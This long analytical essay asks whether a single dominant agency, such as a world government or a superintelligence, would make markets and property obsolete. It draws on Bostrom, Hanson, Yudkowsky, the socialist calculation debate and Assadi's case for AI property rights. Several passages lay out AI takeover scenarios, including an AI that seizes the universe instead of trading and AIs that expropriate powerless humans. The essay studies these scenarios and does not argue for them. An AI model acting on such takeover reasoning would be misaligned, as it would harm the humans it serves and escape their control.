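# Would a singleton make markets obsolete?

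## What a singleton is, and what it would mean for markets to become obsolete

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and used it to think about where civilisation might end up. A world government could be a singleton. So could an artificial superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every domain) if it became too strong for anyone to stop. Markets seem to presuppose many owners, none of whom can simply take what the others have. Some people therefore conclude that if one agent could take anything, buying and selling would continue only as long as that agent wanted, and might become pointless.

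Much of the dispute dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson observed that most conflicts in modern society happen inside "systems of peace and property", where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He hoped that the firms behind the next great technology would likewise seek profits and come to depend on one another. Yudkowsky thought some technologies would give a single agent the option of ruling everything, and he found a future without a singleton abhorrent.

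The argument revived in 2026, when the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that society aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it could steer itself towards a very good future. The philosopher Simon Goldstein suggested that markets might be the best route there, and Toby Ord disputed how strongly economic theory supports this. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop the position at length, defending markets under democratic government for a far future that includes advanced AI and space colonies.

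### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. He says it can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whoever controls those two decides how much of their income people keep and who holds which land.

A democratic world republic could be a singleton, despite its billions of voters, because their votes produce decisions that nobody outside can overrule. A world dictatorship could also qualify, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine, provided no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom deliberately leaves open whether a singleton is good, bad or neutral, and it need not be monolithic. It might contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their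 own ends, as a liberal democracy does, or only enforce a few background rules, almost unnoticed. The definition therefore does not rule out a market inside a singleton.

Bostrom's oddest example of a singleton has no government. In it, a moral code requires its followers to treat fellow followers better than outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor one another well enough, the remaining outsiders do better by joining, and the code becomes universal. Bostrom counts this as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. A code that only required people to keep their contracts and leave each other's goods alone would probably not qualify, since nobody could use it to levy a tax or redraw a boundary, yet it would supply much of what a market needs. A code that also laid down what to produce, and for whom,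 would qualify.

A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies lie within reach, because it would still have to bargain with them. If neither side could subdue the other, they would form a multipolar world, which has several top-level powers, none able to dominate the rest. However, several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

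Some economists use "singleton" more narrowly. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to mean a single superintelligence that dominates the planet, and treats the prospect as science fiction that economists should nevertheless examine. This definition excludes a world republic. Bostrom's broader definition is more useful for thinking about markets, because an elected world parliament and an AI could both override a sale, and the interesting question is what would stop either of them.

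### A decisive advantage that nobody used

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world, whether or not the holder does so. Bostrom discusses it in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, separates the chapter's two questions of whether some project will gain such an advantage and whether it will then use the advantage to make a singleton. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 2008, when he defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to leave somebody with the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not that agent takes it.

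Capability alone does not settle even the first of these. KatjaGrace points out that AI systems might together outproduce all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She regards that as the usual outcome for new technologies. The advantage also depends on how strong the opposition is. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on an effective altruism forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

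The hard case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's chapter, describes two courses that people seriously discussed, neither of which produced a singleton. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened, or carried out, a first strike to destroy the Soviet capacity to develop a bomb. John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory, advocated this, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported it. Or the United States could have used its monopoly to bargain for a world authority. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, a version of this bargain, a United Nations agency would have taken over nuclear capacity, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could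 easily outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed.

Readers in KatjaGrace's group disagreed about whether the United States really had a decisive advantage. One thought that dropping a few bombs on Soviet cities, and more before the country could recover, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, that bombers would have had to get past a good air force, and that a strike might only have pushed Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. In the forum thread *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one commenter judged that the United States "probably" had the advantage and did not press it, but asked to hear from someone who knew the history better. Goldstein and Salib hold that no entity in history has had uncontested military and economic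 dominance, but that is a stricter standard, since a power can face opposition and still be able to defeat it.

Another participant in the same thread noted that killing millions of people outside self-defence would have been politically unacceptable, and concluded that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on the holder's values. It seems clearer to say that values affect whether a holder uses a decisive advantage, not whether it has one. A government that could conquer the world but refuses to still has the advantage. On that reading, if the American monopoly was decisive, the case shows that a decisive advantage does not automatically produce a singleton.

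The case also shows how coarse this kind of advantage can be. If a Soviet exporter had asked a price that Washington disliked in 1947, the bomb would have been of little help in lowering it. The bomb contributed far more to the first of Bostrom's powers, preventing threats, than to the second, controlling the features of a domain. Dictating market results requires a good deal of the second power.

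Bostrom's reasons for American restraint apply poorly to machines. States seldom risk everything they have to gain more, conspirators have to fear one another, and conquest by nuclear war would have been appallingly destructive. A superintelligent agent might want more resources just as strongly however many it had, have no internal factions, and be able to take control by much less destructive means. This is plausible but not certain, because it depends on what the agent values and how large its lead is.

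Singletons can also arise without any such advantage. Bostrom imagines that broad support for one might build gradually if problems such as arms races seemed unsolvable without it. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton by one route or another. If no AI can pull ahead, Yudkowsky's fallback is for uploads (human minds running on computers) to set up a common constitutional order under majority control.

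### What a market needs

A market is exchange at agreed prices between separate owners whose property and contracts somebody enforces. Without separate owners there is no trade, however much is produced. A commenter in KatjaGrace's group imagined becoming 10,000 times better at building houses and building one only for himself; the local economy, measured by what people trade, would not grow. A superintelligence could likewise move vast quantities of goods among its own parts without trading. It might even assign the goods numbers that guide its choices as prices would, but this would be accounting, since there is only one owner.

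Enforcement makes it reasonable to pay today for delivery next year, or to build on land that a stronger neighbour wants. Goldstein and Salib describe prices as carrying information about scarcity, preferences and forgone alternatives, so that nobody needs to know everything about the economy. Newcomers must also be free to enter, because the pressure on an established firm comes from anyone who might do the job better. If they can't enter, there may still be prices but no competition.

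Even then, a monopolist is much less powerful than a singleton. The American government broke up Standard Oil, which had dominated its industry, but by definition nobody could break up a singleton against its will.

### Three ways to be obsolete, and a test

People who say that a dominant agent would make markets obsolete may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

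A singleton might make markets obsolete by coordinating production better than prices do. On this view, markets are a way to coordinate people who each know a little, and a sufficiently capable mind could collect that knowledge and work out who should produce what. Goldstein and Salib resist this claim, partly because they think people can't articulate much of the knowledge markets use and reveal it only by choosing among priced goods.

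Other owners might instead hold their property only while the agent permits it. Shops might stay open and prices might change every day, but the agent would always be able to expropriate property, meaning take it without the owner's consent or adequate payment. This power wouldn't depend on the agent's skill as a planner, since it could seize a steelworks even if it couldn't run one well.

The agent might also have nothing to gain from exchange. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with hostile or indifferent goals and a decisive lead, choosing between trading for a payoff of 10 and taking over the universe for a payoff of 1,000. He expected it to take over. This AI would still gain from trade, although the example is often read as saying it wouldn't. It rejects trade only because it would gain more by taking over, which assumes that it is able to do so and that nothing in its values or prior agreements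 forbids it. The figures illustrate the claim but don't support it. Hanson replied that an AI which by definition sees itself in a total war will of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had yet to say what made an AI "unfriendly".

The permission reading needs a more precise definition, because a market that exists only because the dominant agent permits it can look exactly like one that doesn't depend on permission. A market is a formality if its results would not stand when the dominant agent preferred different ones. For example, if a mine is sold to the highest bidder but the dominant agent would rather somebody else had it, the test is whether the sale would still stand.

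The test has to suppose that the agent dislikes the result of this particular sale. If the agent lets the sale stand anyway because it is bound by a rule of respecting sales, its market is more than a formality. An agent that has respected sales only because it has not yet disliked one fails the test, even after many years of undisturbed trade. Past conduct is therefore weak evidence. One has to know what holds the agent to the rule, and whether it could quietly drop the rule when it became inconvenient.

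Any modern state can expropriate, so a sceptic can object with some force that existing markets fail as well. Goldstein and Salib argue that if one private company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, voters would find it politically easy to take the company over and share out the proceeds. Standard Oil won its dominance in the market and was still broken up. But a minister who merely dislikes the buyer of a mine usually has to accept him, because courts and elections stand in the way and because plundering owners harms the state itself. Bostrom lists some of the consequences for such a state: other states overtake it or intervene, part of its population leaves, and better-run neighbours set an example for reformers. A singleton would face none of these outside checks, only internal ones such as a constitution, a division of powers, or the agent's own values.

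So the test's answer is a matter of degree. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a singleton is a kind of operating system for the galaxy, in which an 80 per cent majority of the population controls the master account. No individual or bare majority could overturn the sale of a mine there, but an 80 per cent majority could. Most present-day owners would probably accept those terms.

### The argument in premises

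With the terms in place, the case for obsolescence comes apart into six premises.

1. One agent will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. That agent will use its advantage to become a singleton.
3. Nobody else will then be able to defend property, or enforce a contract, against it.
4. Neither its values, nor an earlier promise, nor the design of its institutions will hold it to market results that it dislikes.
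5. It will be able to plan production and distribution at least as well as prices could guide them.
6. It will gain less by trading with other owners than by taking what they have.

The first four claims are enough to show that any surviving market is a formality, but not that no market survives. That conclusion also requires the claims about planning and trade, because an agent that could not replace prices, or that benefited from dealing with free owners, would have a reason to keep markets. Winning the argument about planning does not settle the whole question, though defenders of markets sometimes treat it as if it does. A ruler who finds prices useful may leave most of them alone and still confiscate any mine it wants.

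The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, about what could bind the agent. The third follows almost directly from Bostrom's definition, at least for a singleton that acts as one body, though a world republic whose courts could rule against its own officials would complicate it. Even if the first two are false, a singleton could still form by consent. If the fourth is false, real markets could survive the arrival of a singleton.

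Yudkowsky's reason for wanting some global order is also a reason to doubt that markets are safe as long as no singleton arises. He argued that when many agents can physically attack one another, they pour resources into defence and deterrence, and that without a central system of property rights for selling the universe to the highest bidder, they race to grab it. Having several great powers is not enough to make a market, because someone still has to enforce the contracts between them. Hanson did not deny that one might want a singleton if one could choose what kind, but he worried about the war that people might fight to create it.

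## Could one planner do without market prices?

Economists debated the fifth premise, that a single agent could plan at least as well as prices could guide it, long before people worried about superintelligence. In what is called the socialist calculation debate, they argued about whether planners could work out sensibly what to produce and how if the state owned every mine, factory and railway. The debate also applies to a singleton that owns everything, because the supposed difficulty comes from having only one owner, whoever that owner is.

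### A railway with no prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that citizens could still swap the consumer goods the state gave them, and that planners could note the rates at which they did so, such as one cigar for five cigarettes. He also accepted that planners might know exactly which goods people needed most. But he argued that they could not find the cheapest way to make those goods, because nobody would buy or sell equipment such as blast furnaces, so it would have no price.

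Mises gave the example of a proposed railway. It would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. A private company can express all of these in money and compare the savings with the cost. Planners without market prices would have only quantities such as hours of labour and tonnes of iron, which can't be added together, so they would have to decide by vague estimate.

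In *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*, a postscript to Mises's essay, Salerno insists that Mises meant socialism was literally impossible, not just inefficient. One of Mises's concessions weakens that claim. He allowed that planners might be able to value any means of production by working out how much less well they could satisfy people's needs without it. He thought this wouldn't help, because they could not express the results in a common unit, as money prices do. He also argued that no single human mind, however cunning, could master all the possibilities of production. A superintelligence directly challenges this last argument, and a small example is enough to cast doubt on the one about a common unit.

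### Prices that nobody pays

Suppose a planner can make two goods, A and B, each worth 3 to it. A unit of A takes 2 units of energy and 1 chip-hour (an hour's use of a computer chip). A unit of B takes 1 unit of energy and 2 chip-hours. The planner has 100 units of energy and 80 chip-hours, so its problem is to

maximise 3A + 3B, subject to 2A + B ≤ 100 and A + 2B ≤ 80.

If the planner makes only A, it runs out of energy after making 50 units, worth 150, and leaves 30 chip-hours idle. If it makes only B, it runs out of chip-hours after making 40 units, worth 120. The best plan is 40 A and 20 B, which uses up both resources and is worth 180.

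If the planner gets one more unit of energy, the best plan shifts to 40⅔ A and 19⅔ B, and its value rises by 1 to 181. That increase is energy's shadow price, the amount one more unit adds to the best achievable result. An extra chip-hour also adds 1. These are the values Mises described, reached by adding a unit instead of withdrawing one. They do share a common unit, because the planner measures both against the same total, and the planner can calculate them without anyone buying or selling anything.

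The planner can use these numbers much as a firm uses prices. An engineer might propose a third good that takes 2 units of energy and 2 chip-hours to make. Those resources would otherwise produce A and B worth 4, so the new good is worth making if one unit is worth more than 4. The planner can work this out without redoing the whole plan. It has to recalculate the numbers after large changes, though. For example, once it has 160 units of energy, more energy is worth nothing because chip-hours run out first.

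Defenders of markets knew this. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wrote that even a single mind that had all the data would have to assign each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan. So a singleton that abolished markets would still need prices of this kind. But the example assumed that each good was worth 3 and that the planner knew how to make it. Much of the later debate is about where a planner would get such facts.

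### Lange's computer

The first reply to Mises was mathematical. The economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a system of simultaneous equations could describe equilibrium in a socialist economy. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board did not need to solve them. It could announce arbitrary prices, raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand.

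In the example, suppose the board starts with energy at 1.5 and chip-hours at 0.5. A unit of A then costs 3.5 to make and loses money, while a unit of B costs 2.5 and earns a profit. The managers all switch to B, run out of chip-hours at 40 units and leave 60 units of energy unused. The board responds by raising the price of chip-hours and cutting the price of energy. If it changes them too much, the managers all switch to A. Even at the right prices, they would break even on any quantity of either good, so somebody would still have to tell them to make 40 units of A and 20 of B. Real production is seldom this rigid, but the example shows that trial and error can be clumsy.

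Lange came to agree about the clumsiness and blamed it on markets in general. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he answered the old objection with "so what's the trouble?" and proposed putting the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He regarded the market as a pre-electronic computing device that was slow and liable to swing back and forth without ever settling. A computer can try out bad prices without any factory acting on them.

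He still left markets a role. He thought some economies were too complex for any computer, and socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, so planners would have to check their forecasts against actual sales. He trusted current prices less for long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions behind them. For example, people did not want television sets until there was a television industry. For these investments, he proposed that planners choose an objective, such as the fastest growth of national income, and calculate future shadow prices from it.

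More computing power weakens the objection about complexity, but perhaps less than it seems to. An economy full of advanced machines would be far more complicated than the one Lange had in mind, so the planning problem would grow along with the computing power. A faster computer also doesn't determine what the economy should produce. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a planning method that starts from a list of desired outputs, but expressly does not address how to choose them.

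### How large could one firm become?

Firms already plan without prices internally. Managers usually assign work directly instead of auctioning it. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase explained this by the cost of using markets. Buyers and sellers have to find out prices, negotiate and draw up contracts, so giving an instruction is often cheaper. But instructions become harder to get right as a firm grows. Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

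That account doesn't set a fixed limit on a firm's size. AI that made management cheaper would raise the limit, while AI that made contracts cheaper would lower it. Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that one firm couldn't own everything and still be able to calculate. A steel firm that owns a coal mine can set an internal price for its coal because other people buy and sell coal. A firm that owned all the coal, and every other resource, would have no market price to copy.

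Mises had already pointed out that the branches of a large enterprise can keep meaningful accounts only because markets elsewhere set prices for what they use. He thought state-owned firms managed for the same reason, since they were surrounded by private trade. He argued that if a state coal syndicate charged a state iron syndicate for coal, the charge would not be a real price unless each syndicate owned its means of production.

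The example with A and B counts against Rothbard's claim as he made it, because one firm owning all the energy and all the chips could calculate what each was worth to its plan. A weaker version of the claim seems right, however, because the firm would lose a check that market prices provide. Mises noted that a producer who can't make a profit at market prices learns that others have found better uses for the same materials. If the universal firm has the wrong recipe for A, its shadow prices will be wrong too, and no rival's higher bid for energy will alert it to the error. It would have to find its mistakes by testing its own forecasts, without outsiders who had staked money on a different view.

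### Knowledge that is scattered, and knowledge that isn't there yet

Hayek shifted the debate from calculation to knowledge. If a planner had all the relevant information, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But people hold that information in scattered and often contradictory pieces. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent earns a living from knowing about short-lived opportunities. Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be crucial to a decision.

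His example of how prices get round this is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of users economise or switch to substitutes without knowing why it rose.

This is a good argument for leaving decisions to whoever is on the spot, but a weaker one for separate ownership. A singleton could station copies of itself at every port, send them updated shadow prices and let each decide locally. If all the copies had the same goal, planning would be highly decentralised without there being a market.

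Hayek later made a different argument in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968), that competition is a way of finding facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. For example, nobody can collect the best design for a café from a city's residents, because nobody knows it until several cafés have opened and some have failed. This argument is also conditional, since Hayek said that if anyone really did know all the facts economists call data, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to them. He considered that condition unrealistic, and for human planners it was.

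Goldstein and Salib use a similar distinction to assess AI. They accept that computers can aggregate information (combine and analyse it) on a scale no earlier planner could manage, but they doubt that AI could take over eliciting it from the people who have it. On the stronger of two views they take from Hayek, there may be nothing to elicit beforehand, because a person forms her valuation when she faces a price and chooses. They add, relying on the welfare theorems, that even a perfect planner could not make everyone better off than ideal markets would. A ruler might still choose to plan if the results were equally good.

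### What economists now expect of AI

The most direct recent challenge to Hayek comes from the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), who think AI is making local knowledge portable. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. If only the manager can hold this local knowledge, the model implies that she should own the café too. She then has something to fall back on if she and headquarters quarrel, so she has more reason to learn.

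Once AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, coordination counts for more. Let λ be the factor by which effort pays better when headquarters runs the cafés jointly, and let α be the share of her effort's return that a manager could secure alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return by more than 1.6. A version with many managers adds a limit on attention. If there are N local businesses and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

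λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a hundred cafés and the same α, a headquarters that can follow ten of them meets the condition if λ exceeds about 12. If AI lets it follow all hundred, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may win even when λ is lower.

As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields, whose head office in the 1980s used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and give away samples. They also cite Walmart, which linked its stores by satellite and moved stocking decisions to its central managers. The share of sales going to the four largest firms in American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This is decent evidence that information technology helps large firms, though other things also changed in those decades. It doesn't test Rothbard's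 claim, because Walmart buys its goods and hires its staff in markets, and can check its internal figures against the prices it pays.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the chapter, argues that the same technology could also favor decentralization. Headquarters has much of the tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and a franchisee who could get it from AI might not need the franchise. He also doubts that a model of the firm can support conclusions about command economies. The model does look too limited for that. Its results come from how ownership affects people's willingness to make an effort, and a singleton staffed by its own copies might not have trouble motivating them.

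Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list three limits of their own. AI may do badly on rare cases with little data and on very idiosyncratic tastes, though they expect both limits to shrink as AI improves. Signals also take time to travel, so machines on Mars must often act without waiting for Earth. The economist Daron Acemoglu is less sure that more data would answer Hayek's objection. In a column that ran in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work*, he reads Hayek as implying that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed information. But he also asks whether markets will keep using information in a decentralised way when a few corporations build the AI that everyone consults.

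Some people reject the terms of the comparison because markets convey so little information. Traders tell one another what they will pay and little else, and often have reason to hide the rest. By one rough count, fifteen house cats have as many synapses as one human, but no system of trade among the cats would enable them to do algebra. A planner that could exchange whole models of the world with its parts might likewise outthink any market made up of those parts.

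The analogy works well for a singleton's own machinery but less well for the people living under it, whose minds would still be separate from the planner's. Unless they let the planner read their brains, they would have to convey what they want through speech and behaviour, and they might have reasons to mislead it. People might also change their expectations once they know that someone is planning around them, which would put the planner's model out of date as soon as the planner acts. This worry came up in a discussion on the Cosmos Institute blog, where one reader replied that such arguments rule out a totally planned economy but not one far more centralised than today's.

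### Getting honest answers

Suppose the planner in the two-good example now serves two groups, one that wants only A and one that wants only B. It no longer knows that each unit is worth 3, so it asks them. If the goods are free, the first group can gain by exaggerating. Claiming that A is worth 5 wouldn't change the plan, but any claim above 6 would make 50 A and no B look best. The first group would then get ten more units, worth 30 to it, and the second would lose goods worth 60. More computing power wouldn't help, because the planner's calculation is already correct for the false value it was given.

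Charging the groups shadow prices stops them from exaggerating what the goods are worth to them, but gives them a reason to understate it. If the first group claims that A is worth only 1.6, the best plan is still 40 A and 20 B, but under the recalculated shadow prices the group pays 1.6 a unit instead of 3.

Economists have a remedy that grew out of William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions. The planner charges each group for the value the other loses because of its presence. Without the first group, the second would get 40 B, worth 120. With it, the second gets 20 B, worth 60, so the first group pays 60. It values its own goods at 120, leaving a gain of 60. If it exaggerated enough to get 50 A, worth 150, it would pay 120 and gain only 30. If it understated its valuation, it would either get the same result or lose the goods. Each group therefore does best by reporting honestly, and the planner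 doesn't need to be superintelligent to set up these charges.

But the remedy works only if the groups don't collude, know what the goods are worth to them, and have money of their own that the planner won't take back later. If people suspect that the planner will use their answers to set next year's tax, they will distort them, and the planner may be unable to convince them that it won't. A planner that can take property at will may therefore find it harder to learn what people want.

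A superintelligence might be able to learn what people value by watching what they do instead of asking them. People would find it hard to keep up a lie in everything they do. It might even predict choices that people haven't yet faced, which would partly answer the stronger view that valuations don't exist until people choose. Nobody knows how accurate such predictions could be. Where they were inaccurate, the planner could still offer people real choices with real budgets.

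That would preserve much less of the market than Goldstein and Salib want. People would choose among finished goods, and perhaps among jobs, while the planner owned the mines and factories. Mises thought that socialism could keep a market in consumer goods but would fail without one in capital goods. If AI can do the calculating, the consumer market is harder to replace, because people reveal what they want through what they buy.

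### Whose ends the plan serves

All of this assumes that the singleton cares what its inhabitants want. In Hayek's version of the problem, people pursue ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", so a planner that serves them has to learn how much each end matters to them. This would be a serious problem for a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence, and would give either one its own reason to let people choose and spend.

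A singleton with its own goal doesn't have this problem. If it wants the largest possible telescope, it already knows what a tonne of glass is for and doesn't have to ask anybody how much they would mind going without it. The values are its own, as in the first version of the example, and what remains is closer to Hayek's problem of logic.

A singleton would still be ignorant of many facts about the physical world, so it would still need to make discoveries. It could set rival teams to design the same mirror and keep the better result, without either team owning anything. But a single agent would decide which ideas got a trial, whereas in a market, an inventor turned down by one investor can try another. A careful singleton might fund some projects that it expected to fail, but if its copies shared a blind spot, they might all miss the same idea. It might therefore invent more slowly, but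 it still wouldn't need prices that other people set.

The knowledge argument for keeping markets is therefore strongest when the singleton wants to serve the people living under it. It gives a singleton that is indifferent to those people little reason to keep markets once it has machines to replace what they know and do.

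## Would property survive if its owners could not defend it?

We could know whether a singleton needs prices and still not know whether other people's property would be safe from it. The hardest case is owners who can't fight and have no work to sell, and most people may one day be in that position.

### Retiring among robots

In "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argued that humans could live comfortably on their savings among vastly more capable robots if the robots settled disputes with humans under the same law that they used among themselves. He disagreed both with his students, most of whom told him in 2009 that they wanted robots that were short, stupid and easily killed, and with experts at a workshop around the same time, who mostly thought it very important that robots have the right values. Hanson compared choosing robots to choosing a country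 to live in. People who need to earn a living look for neighbours who will pay for their skills, whereas retired people mostly want cheap goods and protection from thieves. He argued that humans will be like the retired once robots are vastly more capable, because they will have little to sell.

In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he explained why robots might keep to such a law. He wanted courts to enforce retirement and inheritance contracts so consistently that the practice became entrenched. Later generations would then fear that breaking old people's contracts would undermine contracts in general, including the ones they relied on. He admitted that this might not work in every scenario.

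Even strict respect for contracts might not protect human owners. A commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that hyperinflation could wipe out humans' savings without anyone breaking a contract. A law that applies equally to everyone can also ruin a minority with unusual needs. The same commenter imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal, after which every new human would have to buy it at the market rate.

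Shared values could in principle do much more for humans than law. People gain a lot by trading with the rest of the world, but they would gain far more if the rest of the world wanted above all to please them. The advantage of law is that outsiders can check whether others obey it. It is easier to find out whether a company paid its staff on time than whether it cares about them, and the same is probably true of an AI much cleverer than its inspectors. But checking helps only if somebody can act on the findings. If one AI soon controls everything, its values matter more than any rule it has agreed to. A commenter on Hanson's 2009 post similarly objected that markets have been fair only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, and that nothing would stop them under a singleton.

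### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi develops the idea of unravelling into a longer argument and proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own things. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Goldstein and Salib make a similar proposal, but they rely on AIs wanting to buy human labour, whereas Assadi assumes that humans may have no work to sell.

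Assadi thinks secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. Two friends who lose each other at a station may both walk to the clock for the same reason. AIs that owned things would depend on everyone continuing to respect property. If some of them took everything humans had, each of the others would have to wonder whether it was next, and would work and invest less. Assadi doesn't think this depends on human instincts, noting that hunter-gatherers typically make a successful hunter share his kill and sometimes murder one who refuses.

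Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else's property would then look unsafe too. He acknowledges that this is a thought experiment, and other explanations fit it about as well. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him in February 2026 for the AI safety podcast AXRP, pointed out in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that Alaskans would fight back and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. Humans might be unable to fight back against superintelligent machines, and the machines might not easily imagine being in the humans' position.

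Assadi also cites War Communism, the period from 1918 to 1921 when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' crops and eliminated private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) by almost 60 per cent. A world war and a civil war must account for some of this. The Bolsheviks also robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so the collapse is poor evidence of what would happen after robbing owners who produce nothing.

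Tasmania is the most plausible historical case Assadi knows of in which one side gained by taking everything from the other. When Europeans met the islanders around 1800, rising seas had isolated the islanders for about 12,000 years. By Assadi's account, they had lost much of their technology and had no authorities with whom anyone could negotiate. Settlers killed many of them in a brief war, and the colonists removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi blames the size of the gap between the two sides and the lack of any shared system of property. He hopes that AIs will improve gradually and join the human economy while they still need it, so that AIs and humans live under the same laws before the gap between them grows as wide.

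Conquerors have often taken less than they could, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But owners who keep something can still lose a great deal. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to teach the Cherokees to farm more intensively, so that they would need much less land and the United States could take the rest through what Assadi calls semi-coerced sales. When Filan pressed him, Assadi agreed that this policy was economically rational, though he did not call it just. He thinks Andrew Jackson's later decision to break the treaties and expel the Cherokees was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. The risk of alarming other owners therefore seems to deter conquerors from taking everything much more than from taking most of it.

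### Where the argument stops

AIs would not need to preserve the present system if they had something better to coordinate on. One of the three rival focal points Assadi considers is recognising property only for those with superhuman powers of coordination. He doubts AIs would choose this, because even perfectly rational parties can have trouble revealing what they know and binding their future selves, so AIs would probably still need property to keep the peace. Another is recognising property for all AIs and no humans. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing up the world don't lead to war, and that coalitions might well include both humans and AIs, particularly if humans hadn't given AIs a common grievance by denying them rights.

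The remaining possibility is that a single superintelligence owns everything. Assadi concedes that if it could defeat humanity alone and then supply all its own needs, it would have no instrumental reason to respect anyone's property, meaning no reason that comes from its other goals. It would have no other agent that mattered to coordinate with, and none that would draw a lesson from a theft. He thinks this case is unlikely because he expects AI to improve too gradually for one system to leave all the others behind. In the interview he concedes the same about a well-coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and stops depending on it.

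The concession removes one reason to respect property but not others, such as the agent's values. It also doesn't apply to every singleton. The members of a world republic or a loose federation of AIs could still fear one another, so Assadi's argument would still partly hold among them.

Filan doubted that the argument works even when there are many AIs. He suggested that they could agree to rob only those who do no useful work. Assadi replied that this would reassure nobody for long, because each AI would expect newer models to make it obsolete while it still had savings, and the same rule would then let others rob it. This is a good reply as long as AIs keep becoming obsolete, but it is weaker if the leading AIs can keep upgrading themselves, or if AI design eventually reaches a limit, as Filan thought it might. As a fallback, Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might respond with something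 like a general strike.

Filan pointed out that humans don't spare pigs in the hope that future AIs will spare humans. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, so killing them doesn't undermine one, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might someday treat them. AIs would know from the start that stronger AIs were coming. That is a real difference, but Filan had the impression that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they have certainly thought about how AIs might treat them.

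He also worried that AIs might learn to coordinate in ways that humans couldn't take part in, just as ants can't join a company. Assadi answered with Katja Grace's argument that people would happily hire ants to clean pipes if ants could understand an offer. He added that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon leaves his property alone. But Amazon answers to courts that neither it nor the ice cream seller controls, so the example shows more about the courts than about Amazon's fear of setting a precedent.

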